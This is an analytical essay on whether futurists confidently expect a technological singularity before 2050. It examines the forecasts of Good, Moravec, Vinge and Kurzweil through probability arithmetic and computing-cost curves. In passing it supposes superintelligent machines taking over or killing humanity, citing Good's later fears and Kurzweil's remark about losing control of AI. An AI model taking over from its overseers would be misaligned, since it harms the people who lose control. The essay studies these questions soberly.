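# Do serious futurists hold with high confidence that a technological singularity will come before 2050?

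## What the claim says and how to test a forecast against it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in human affairs so large that people living before it could not foresee life after it. Most writers on the subject expect it to come from intelligence greater than human, usually in machines. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" ahead. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism that many later accounts rely on, which he called an intelligence explosion. A machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and capability would rise very fast. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by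 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, combined the word with this mechanism and made the term widely known. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership with a book in 2005.

Commentators often describe futurists, and transhumanists in particular, as nearly certain that machine superintelligence will transform the world before 2050. This claim has four parts: an event (a singularity), a date (before 2050), a credence (the probability a person assigns to the event), and a condition, usually left unstated, such as that no war or collapse halts science first. A forecast can match the claim on three of these parts and differ on the fourth.

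In this test, high confidence means a credence of at least 90%, and near-certainty means a credence of at least 95%. These cut-offs are conventions, but some number is necessary because "likely" can mean anything from slightly better than even odds to almost 100%.

### Who counts as a serious futurist

A serious futurist is someone with a published, argued position on the long-term future of technology. Futurists can come from any profession. Vinge taught mathematics, and other contributors to the debate are philosophers, economists and programmers. They can also reach any conclusion, because counting only people who expect a singularity soon would make the claim about futurists true by selection. The economist Robin Hanson therefore counts as much as Vinge, whom he pressed in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an early meeting place for transhumanists (Finney, Hanson and colleagues,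 1998).

Transhumanists should be considered separately because transhumanism is a view about what is desirable and doesn't include a date. It holds that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, an attempt at a broad consensus statement of the position, discusses the singularity alongside cryonics, uploading and longer lives. Someone can want all of these and still think that human-level AI is two centuries away.

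Even the label "singularitarian" does not imply confidence that a singularity will happen. A transhumanist writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) cites a leading advocate's definition of a singularitarian as someone who believes the singularity is "possible and desirable". A person can consider an event possible while giving it only a 5% chance. The same writer warns that people who insist the singularity is inevitable invite the charge of lacking rigour, so the difference between believing it possible and believing it inevitable was clear enough within the movement.

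### Three meanings of "singularity"

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term and identified three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the future of AI, had described much the same three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and split each school's thesis into a modest core claim and a strong one.

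The accelerating-change school's core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress also follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date the arrival of artificial intelligence fairly precisely. Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in this school.

Vinge's prediction-horizon school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all progress so far. It argues that once something smarter takes over that work, the future will be different in kind. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart, just as predicting a chess computer's moves requires playing at its level.

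An intelligence explosion in the core sense needs only a feedback loop in which intelligence makes technology that improves intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and machines pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. This conflicts with the strong horizon thesis, under which nobody can describe the world after that arrival. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after faster minds take it over, which is false under the strong explosion thesis.

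The conflict matters for confidence because only the accelerating-change school offers a method for fixing a date. The intelligence-explosion theory gives a reason to expect rapid progress once machines cross a threshold, but no reason to expect them to cross it in 2040 rather than 2140. The horizon thesis concerns what follows the event. In the 1998 exchange, Vinge reduced his view to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson complained that Vinge did not include his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast in his concept, and would not defend them.

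Even on the accelerating-change view, the date of a singularity can depend heavily on a choice of threshold. Suppose that knowledge X grows at the rate X′ = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ = 1, X grows exponentially and is finite at every date. If φ > 1, as Sandberg explains, X goes to infinity at a finite date; for φ = 2 and a starting level X₀, that date is 1/(gX₀) years away. An exponential curve has no special point, so anyone who places a singularity on one has picked a threshold. One popular choice is the year in which a $1,000 computer matches all human brains combined, which the usual extrapolation puts at about 2045.

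The faster curve does have a special point, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an example he calls a "speed explosion". In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are human-level machines, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the machines now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Sandberg notes that such a model may still fit growth well for a time before it stops applying. He thinks critics are wrong to dismiss the technological singularity on the grounds that a mathematical one is physically impossible.

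Some uses of "singularity" fall outside all three schools, and a credence attached to one of them proves little. Sandberg records one use in which it means the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and begins to slow. At Singularity University, a teaching organisation, the word has meant roughly the kind of disruption that digital photography brought to film. A forecaster could safely give 99% to another disruption like that before 2050. The futurist David Wood, who reports this usage in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, defines the term much more narrowly, as an unprecedented break in human history that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, runs its course within about a decade, and has an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee.

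### From human-level AI to a singularity

Many forecasts that people quote as predictions of a singularity are predictions of a much smaller event, human-level AI, meaning a machine that does most human intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. Surveys also use the terms high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and artificial general intelligence (AGI), with differing definitions. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

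On the machine route, superintelligence by 2050 requires human-level AI by 2050, and a singularity requires both superintelligence and a transformation of human affairs that people could not have foreseen. Since each event requires the one before it, nobody can consistently give it a higher credence. Suppose someone gives 90% to human-level AI by 2050, 80% to superintelligence by then if human-level AI has come, and 80% to an unforeseeable transformation by then if superintelligence has come. Her credence in a singularity by 2050 is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 58%, so she is only moderately confident of a singularity even though she is highly confident of human-level AI. To reach 90% for the singularity with three equally probable steps, she would need to give each step between 96% and 97%.

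A forecast of superintelligence by 2050 also has to allow for the time between steps. Chalmers argues that superintelligence would follow "soon after" human-level AI, by which he means within decades at each step, though he thinks "within years" is a reasonable guess. If a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence ten years later, the forecast is for 2055. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives a reason why the wait could be short or long. Automated research could speed up further progress through better software, better chip designs, or chip production. Improving software means training new models, while expanding production means building factories. An explosion that needs all three would therefore have to wait for new factories, while software alone might drive one without that delay.

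The ordering has exceptions. Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence include intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Neither requires a machine that matches a person unaided, so a futurist who relies on those routes could consistently rate a singularity as likelier than human-level AI. On the looser accelerating-change reading, a singularity might not require superintelligence. Vinge would not have accepted that reading, because he saw superhumanity as the essence of the event and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches.

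### Credences and dates

A full forecast assigns a probability to every year, but two points from it are usually enough. The 50% year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the 90% year is the year by which she thinks it is 90% likely. High confidence in a singularity by 2050 means a 90% year no later than 2050. A 50% year of 2040 doesn't show whether she has that confidence, because her 90% year could be 2048 or 2120. She has no 90% year if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the event never happens.

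A single date does not show how confident a forecaster is. Two people could both answer "2045", the year Kurzweil names for the singularity, because each gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then. The first trusts a trend to within a few years and gives it 92% by 2050. The second gives it only 55% by 2050 and spreads the rest over the following two centuries and "never". Only the first is highly confident that it will arrive by 2050. A third person might answer "2045" because she thinks it is the single most likely year, while giving the singularity less than an even chance of arriving by then.

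Wood therefore thinks it far better to estimate the likelihood of a singularity by a given date than to predict firmly that it will have arrived. He argues that transistors no longer shrink at the old pace and that software breakthroughs follow no simple curve. A single breakthrough can also lead to more progress than anyone expected, as deep learning did around 2012.

Published forecasts often give a range of dates without a probability. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) sets out the case for believing that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, but the abstract gives no probability, and someone could make that case with many degrees of confidence. Vinge gave at least a rough indication of probability in 1993, when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he meant that each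 of those outcomes had less than a 5% chance, he gave the years between more than 90%; if he meant less than 20%, he gave them more than 60%. Both calculations assume that he counted "never" as "after 2030", and he allows in the same essay that the singularity might not happen at all.

Rankings are even weaker evidence of high confidence. In the 1998 exchange, Vinge ranked the outcomes he would bet on from most to least probable. A very fast takeoff came first, followed by no singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. The list had at least five entries, so the top one could have had a probability of only 30%.

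### The survival condition

Forecasters often attach an assumption that nothing terrible happens first, and some surveys build such an assumption into the question. The assumption raises the number, sometimes by a lot. Let c be the chance of a catastrophe that would prevent a singularity before 2050. All of a person's credence in the singularity then lies in the worlds without that catastrophe, and her credence on the condition that it does not occur is

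P(singularity, given no catastrophe) = P(singularity) / (1 − c).

Someone with an unconditional credence of 80% who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has a credence of 0.80/0.90, or about 89%, conditional on no catastrophe. That is just short of high confidence. For an unconditional credence of 60% to become a conditional credence of 95%, the chance of catastrophe would have to be about 37% (1 − 0.60/0.95). A person with those beliefs could truthfully say she is 95% sure of a singularity by 2050 if civilisation holds together, while putting the overall chance of no singularity by then at 40%.

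| Unconditional credence in a singularity by 2050 | Chance of catastrophe that lifts it to 90% | Chance of catastrophe that lifts it to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 47% |
| 60% | 33% | 37% |
| 70% | 22% | 26% |
| 80% | 11% | 16% |
| 90% | 0% | 5% |

A forecaster who starts at 80% can therefore reach high confidence if she sees a modest risk of catastrophe, but one who starts near 50% would have to think catastrophe before 2050 almost as likely as not.

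A forecast's probability also depends on how much its conditions exclude. Chalmers defends the conclusion that there will be superintelligence within centuries "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he sorts defeaters into situational ones, such as catastrophes and resource shortages, and motivational ones, such as a decision not to build successors. A worldwide ban on AI research would be a defeater but not a disaster, so a credence "absent defeaters" can be higher than one that merely assumes no disaster. Chalmers recognized that if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be nearly trivial.

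Conditioning on human survival can also lower a forecast. Suppose a person thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, and expects nothing else to kill everyone. She then gives a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives and people survive, and a 20% chance that it does not arrive and people survive. Given that humanity is alive in 2050, her probability that superintelligence has arrived is 0.40/0.60, or about 67%, because survival is, for her, evidence that it has not been built. Given only that no earlier catastrophe halts progress, her probability stays at 80%, since she expects no such catastrophe.

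If the forecaster also sees a 10% chance of a war that kills everyone before superintelligence arrives, and keeps her overall credence at 80%, then her credence given no war is 89%. Her credence given that humanity is alive in 2050 is 0.40/0.50, or 80% again. If the war would end advanced science but leave survivors, her credence given survival drops back to 67%. "No catastrophe halts progress" and "humanity survives" are different conditions, so the same beliefs can yield high or middling numbers depending on which one a forecaster has in mind.

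Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future and kept to his dates of 2005 to 2030. This phrase makes the forecast conditional on avoiding catastrophe but doesn't include an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, and "most likely" is again a ranking. In 1993 he had named human extinction as one possible result of the singularity, so it is unclear whether "non-catastrophic" excludes some singularities as well as disasters such as nuclear war.

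## The first dated forecasts, by Good, Moravec and Vinge

### I. J. Good

Good worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker in the Second World War and helped build and run some of the first electronic computers. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. He thought people would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

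This argument assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. Good thought it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. His timing depended on money and hardware. He put the cost of simulating a whole brain at about $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would pay even a small part of that for an unproven idea. But he expected that by about 1980 people working closely with computers would have achieved enough to attract large grants and computers would be much faster and smaller, leaving twenty years of the century to build the machine.

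Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected the machine to transform society "in an unimaginable way". He was therefore describing a singularity in the full sense, but he committed himself only to a credence above 50%. He probably chose his words with care. He was a Bayesian statistician, who treated probabilities as degrees of belief to revise as evidence comes in, and in the same paper he defined reasoning as "logic plus probability". He used the much stronger word "unquestionably" only for what would happen once the machine existed. He also introduced his conclusions as primarily his own opinions.

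Good made several other forecasts around this time. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He was assuming that someone would build one within 100 years, which he thought "odds on". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he offered 1978, "for what it is worth", and added that he might be wrong because machine intelligence could have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and that even if one did, the lesser machines would "almost certainly" transform scientific research and trading. By 1970 his estimate had moved to 1993, give or take a decade, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

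Good's 1959 lecture comes closest to giving a probability for the middle of this century, because his 100-year period ends in 2059. "Odds on" is a betting term for any chance better than even, so it could mean 55% or 95%, though a statistician who meant 95% would probably have said something stronger.

The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. This doesn't show that Good's confidence was unreasonable, since events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. He was closer about the method, expecting the first such machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by reinforcement. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks.

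Good continued to expect an ultra-intelligent machine but changed his mind about what it would do. His 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good wrote in a 1998 biographical note that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

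This reversal changes how conditioning on survival would affect his forecast. If people need the machine to survive, a world where they are still alive is more likely to contain one, so Good's credence given survival should be higher than his overall credence. If the machine is likely to kill them, his credence given survival should be lower. He put no number or deadline on either version, so neither can be turned into a credence for 2050. His published words support a better-than-even chance, but they don't express high confidence, with or without the survival condition.

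### Hans Moravec

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by working out when computers would match the brain's processing power. As a student in the early 1970s, he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

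Moravec's best-known calculation starts with the retina, because scientists know fairly well what it does. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of the book published as *Robot* in 1999, sets it out as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports on edges or motion in a small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
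2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

He then extrapolated the historical fall in the price of computing to estimate when a machine that powerful would be affordable. He had been making such estimates since 1974, and he described how they had changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

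| Time of estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | Expected date of the hardware | Assumed cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | About ten years later | An effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | About 20 years later | An effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030 | A $10,000 computer |
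| 1990s, for *Robot* (1999) | 10¹⁴ | About 2030 | A $1,000 personal computer |

Moravec moved his expected date from the mid-1980s to about 2030, partly because his estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold. He had also stopped expecting a government to pay for a giant machine and was asking when an ordinary buyer could afford a machine as powerful as the brain. His first two dates had depended on a level of funding that never came.

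Errors in the brain estimate change the forecast date fairly little. In 1974 Moravec found that the cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade. If computing gets cheaper at that rate, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the date only five years too early. The price trend also held up reasonably well. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found that a billion floating-point operations per second cost about $3, compared with roughly $1 on a graph Moravec drew in 1997.

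It is much less clear that human-level AI will arrive when the hardware does. Moravec claims in the *Robot* chapter that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". In support, he argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get faster computers. He had been more cautious in a 1978 essay. According to AI Impacts' summary, he projected brain-equivalent hardware within ten years, and expected machines that think as well as people to begin appearing then if software development "kept pace". Without that assumption, the calculation shows when human-level AI might become affordable to run, but researchers would still have to work out how to write the software.

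Moravec's 2004 account gives dates and processing rates but no probabilities. According to AI Impacts, a 2009 article of his predicts AI that rivals human intelligence "well before 2050". This sounds confident, but it gives no probability either. It is also a forecast of human-level AI, and Moravec may have expected the larger transformation to be slow. Vinge uses "soft takeoff" for a transition to superhuman control that takes decades or perhaps more than a century, and he names Moravec's *Robot* as a description of one. If human-level AI came in 2035 and the transition took 30 years, it would end in 2065. Moravec can therefore be said to have firmly predicted human-level AI before 2050, but assigning him a credence of 90% or 95% in a singularity by then would be a guess.

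### Vernor Vinge

The 1993 essay opens with an abstract that has no hedges at all. Within thirty years, it says, people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The body of the essay is more careful. Vinge describes four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
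- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge called this variety another reason for confidence that the event would occur. How much confidence it adds depends on whether the routes could fail together. If the four were independent and each had a 40% chance of success by some date, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 40%. Vinge wrote that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. In notes he added in 2003, printed in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), he said that the fourth does too, indirectly. Because of this shared dependence,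 the chance in this example would be somewhere between 40% and 87%.

Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. He remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A reader could therefore decide that the third route had succeeded long before anything as dramatic as the end of the human era. Vinge would probably not have counted this as the singularity, because he saw runaway growth of intelligence as its essence.

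Vinge gave his dates in a parenthetical remark. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He said nothing else there about how probable he thought those dates were.

The word "surprised" fits a chance of 5% as well as one of 20%. For a forecast about 2050, only the late end of Vinge's range matters, since an arrival before 2005 would also have been an arrival before 2050. If he gave a 5% chance to everything other than an arrival by 2030, he was at least 95% sure of a singularity by 2050. If he gave it a 20% chance, he was 80% sure of an arrival by 2030, and he would reach 90% for 2050 only if half of the remaining 20% fell between 2030 and 2050. That would leave 10% for every later date and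 the possibility that it never happens.

The sentence can also be read literally, as a claim only about when the event would occur if it happens at all. A person could be surprised by a singularity in 2040 and still think there is a 30% chance that one never happens.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never come. "Well, maybe it won't happen at all," he wrote, citing Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds. He also described a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where participants disagreed about the brain's computing power. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than usually assumed, so that machines might fall short by a factor of ten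 billion. At a hundredfold improvement per decade, a thousandfold gap would take 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap would take 50. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was real, hardware progress would probably level off before machines closed it, and the singularity might never come.

Vinge's most confident statements are conditional. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human, there was "little doubt" that more intelligent ones would follow shortly. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, kept in Elon University's database of predictions, he described his claim as "very narrow" and began it with "if we ever succeed in making machines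 as smart as humans".

Each of these conditions lowers the overall credence. Suppose Vinge was 97% sure of a singularity by 2050 if one is possible, and 85% sure that one is possible. His overall credence would be 0.97 × 0.85, or about 82%. A reader who remembers only "it will" would think he was much more confident.

### Vinge on disasters and a future without a singularity

In his 2003 notes Vinge still found the range from 2005 to 2030 reasonable, but he added what he now considered the strongest argument against a singularity, that people might build hardware with the raw power of a brain and never learn to organise it into something superhuman. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Exponential progress in chips would then produce only linear progress in software,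 and there would be no runaway growth. Vinge advised readers to watch how large software projects fared and whether engineers learned to apply biological designs to massively parallel machines.

In 2007 Vinge gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* He again argued that a failure to master software could plausibly prevent a singularity, and he sketched three futures without one: a return to the Cold War's nuclear standoff, a long golden age, and a cycle in which disasters repeatedly knocked civilisation down and people rebuilt it. He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he saw nuclear war as a real danger and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

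A year later, in *Signs of the Singularity*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge made the survival condition explicit. He recalled having said that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, and he stood by this assuming the world avoided catastrophes big enough to stop progress, such as nuclear war, superplagues or climate collapse. This wording is slightly stronger than the original because it means he would also be surprised if the singularity never happened, not only if it happened after 2030.

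Of the three men, Vinge comes closest to the view people attribute to futurists. His event is a true singularity, his deadline is 2030, twenty years before 2050, and his 2008 article makes survival an explicit condition. On a natural reading of "surprised", his credence given no catastrophe was somewhere from 80% to 95% for 2030 and a little higher for 2050. That can fairly be called high confidence, but only the strictest reading of "surprised" would make it near-certainty, and Vinge had recently described how software alone could prevent a singularity without any disaster. His unconditional credence was lower. If he was 90% sure given no catastrophe, and thought there was a 15% chance of a catastrophe that would rule out a singularity, it was about 77%.

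## Ray Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil is probably the main source of the impression that futurists are certain of a singularity. He is an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and music synthesisers, and later became a principal researcher at Google. Vinge gave a range of years for the singularity, but Kurzweil gives two specific dates, 2029 and 2045, and has kept to them for about two decades.

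Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. Human judges in this test exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't reliably tell which one it is. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel to the 2005 book, Kurzweil argues that a machine able to pass would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide this, since answering hard mathematics questions instantly would reveal that it was a machine. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said the 1999 prediction also covered AGI, meaning a computer that can do anything a human can.

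Kurzweil expects the singularity itself, by which he means a merger of people with machines, in 2045. He thinks that in the 2030s people will begin to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. By 2045, he expects the machine part of their minds to be so much larger than the biological part that nobody today can comprehend the result. He writes that we "cannot say with confidence" what life will be like afterwards, so his event counts as a singularity in the full sense.

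Kurzweil's descriptions of the singularity vary. In a Q&A about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said the combined intelligence of humans and machines would increase a billionfold. In his 2024 book, people extend their own minds "many millions-fold". In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he called the singularity the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which sounds more like AI taking over than merging with humans.

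Kurzweil's 2045 prediction could fail even if his 2029 prediction succeeds, though people sometimes treat success on the first as evidence for the second. The merger he predicts for 2045 requires brain implants or tiny machines that can link a living brain to a computer, and people willing to accept them. Medical or regulatory obstacles could delay it for decades after human-level AI arrives. Superintelligence could also arrive by 2050 without any merger, so someone who agrees with Kurzweil about machines might still reject his account of 2045.

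### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his version of the accelerating-change thesis for information technologies. He set it out at length in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In his Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reported that growth in computer speed per unit cost had itself sped up, from doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 to every two years between 1950 and 1966 and every year by the time he was writing.

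The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

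The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that the resources people devote to computing, N, also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge grows in proportion to N times V. The growth rate of W becomes c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially, so W follows a double exponential.

The result depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds knowledge at the same rate. If discoveries get harder to make, growth is slower. For example, if the rate of knowledge growth were proportional to the square root of computing power, W would eventually increase only as the square of time. Kurzweil supports his assumption with historical data, but the equations don't prove it.

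Critics also object that exponential growth never lasts. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows such a curve, but he thinks a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He has written that "we can be confident" that computing will keep accelerating after Moore's law ends. Several past shifts of this kind make another one plausible, but they don't guarantee that it will come on time.

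### From computing power to 2045

Kurzweil turned the trend into a date by comparing machines with brains. The steps below combine the appendix with *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015), which reconstructs the book's main argument.

1. A computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce what a human brain does. This is a hundred times Moravec's later estimate.
2. Ten billion brains therefore have a capacity of about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
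3. People were spending more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and Kurzweil expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030.
4. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A trillion dollars then buys 10²⁶, so one year's new machines match the whole human race.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars is a billion times as much money, so one year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of the human race.

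Kurzweil placed the singularity at step 5 because he thought the changes at step 4 would not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why machines a billion times as powerful as all of humanity would transform human affairs if machines that matched humanity would not. A billion might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something dramatic should surely have happened. In that case, 2045 would be the latest date for the singularity, which could come much earlier. High confidence in a singularity by 2045 would then be more reasonable, provided that computing power is what matters.

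The appendix gives a slightly later date than the main text. It fits this curve to twentieth-century data, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

On this curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. The second date is so close to 2050 that small changes in the assumptions can push it past mid-century. Kurzweil mentions that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his preferred figure. With that estimate, $1,000 buys the capacity of the human race in about 2055.

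The price of computing has also fallen more slowly than the curve predicted. In 2024 Kurzweil reported that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. The curve implies an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. On Science Friday he gave the latest value as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, compared with the 10¹⁶ that the appendix had predicted by around 2023. He also called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which describes ordinary exponential growth, not the double exponential of 2005.

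| Assumptions | Year when $1,000 buys the capacity of ten billion brains |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ calculations per second per brain, 2005 curve | About 2049 |
| 10¹⁹ calculations per second per brain, 2005 curve | About 2055 |
| 10¹⁶ per brain, predicted 2023 level, then doubling every year | About 2056 |
| 10¹⁶ per brain, reported 2024 level and trend | About 2076 |

If the trend he reported in 2024 continues, a trillion dollars of new computers in 2045 would have about 125 times the capacity of ten billion brains, far short of a billion times. Kurzweil can still defend his date, because in the same interview he put human performance at only about a trillion calculations per second, which would raise the 2045 ratio above a million. Spending could also exceed a trillion dollars a year, and better algorithms could get more from each calculation. But he has kept the same year even though the growth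 rate and the brain estimate behind it have both changed. The calculation alone is too sensitive to those inputs to support 90% confidence in a date before 2050.

### Aaronson's and Allen's objections

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, responded to the 2005 book in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He allowed that people might have superintelligent machines a century later, but thought this less likely than many technology enthusiasts supposed. He saw progress in transport and energy slowing down, natural resources running low, the climate changing, and millions of people dying from causes that technology had long been able to prevent. Aaronson doubted that the rest of civilisation was following Kurzweil's smooth curves for computing.

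Kurzweil doesn't seem to have answered the post directly, but he has addressed similar worries. On Science Friday he pointed out that solar and wind energy were doubling every four years, and predicted that they would meet all energy needs within about ten years. He also said that poverty had halved in twenty years, though most people believed it was getting worse. These replies weaken the claim that progress outside computing has stalled. They do less to show that progress will be fast enough for people to merge with machines by 2045, which also requires advances in medicine and engineering.

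Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more technical objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that the law of accelerating returns is a generalisation about past progress, so it may not continue to hold. Faster hardware would not be enough without software as capable as the mind, which would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected this understanding to come slowly because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". They did not rule out a singularity, but they thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether one was near.

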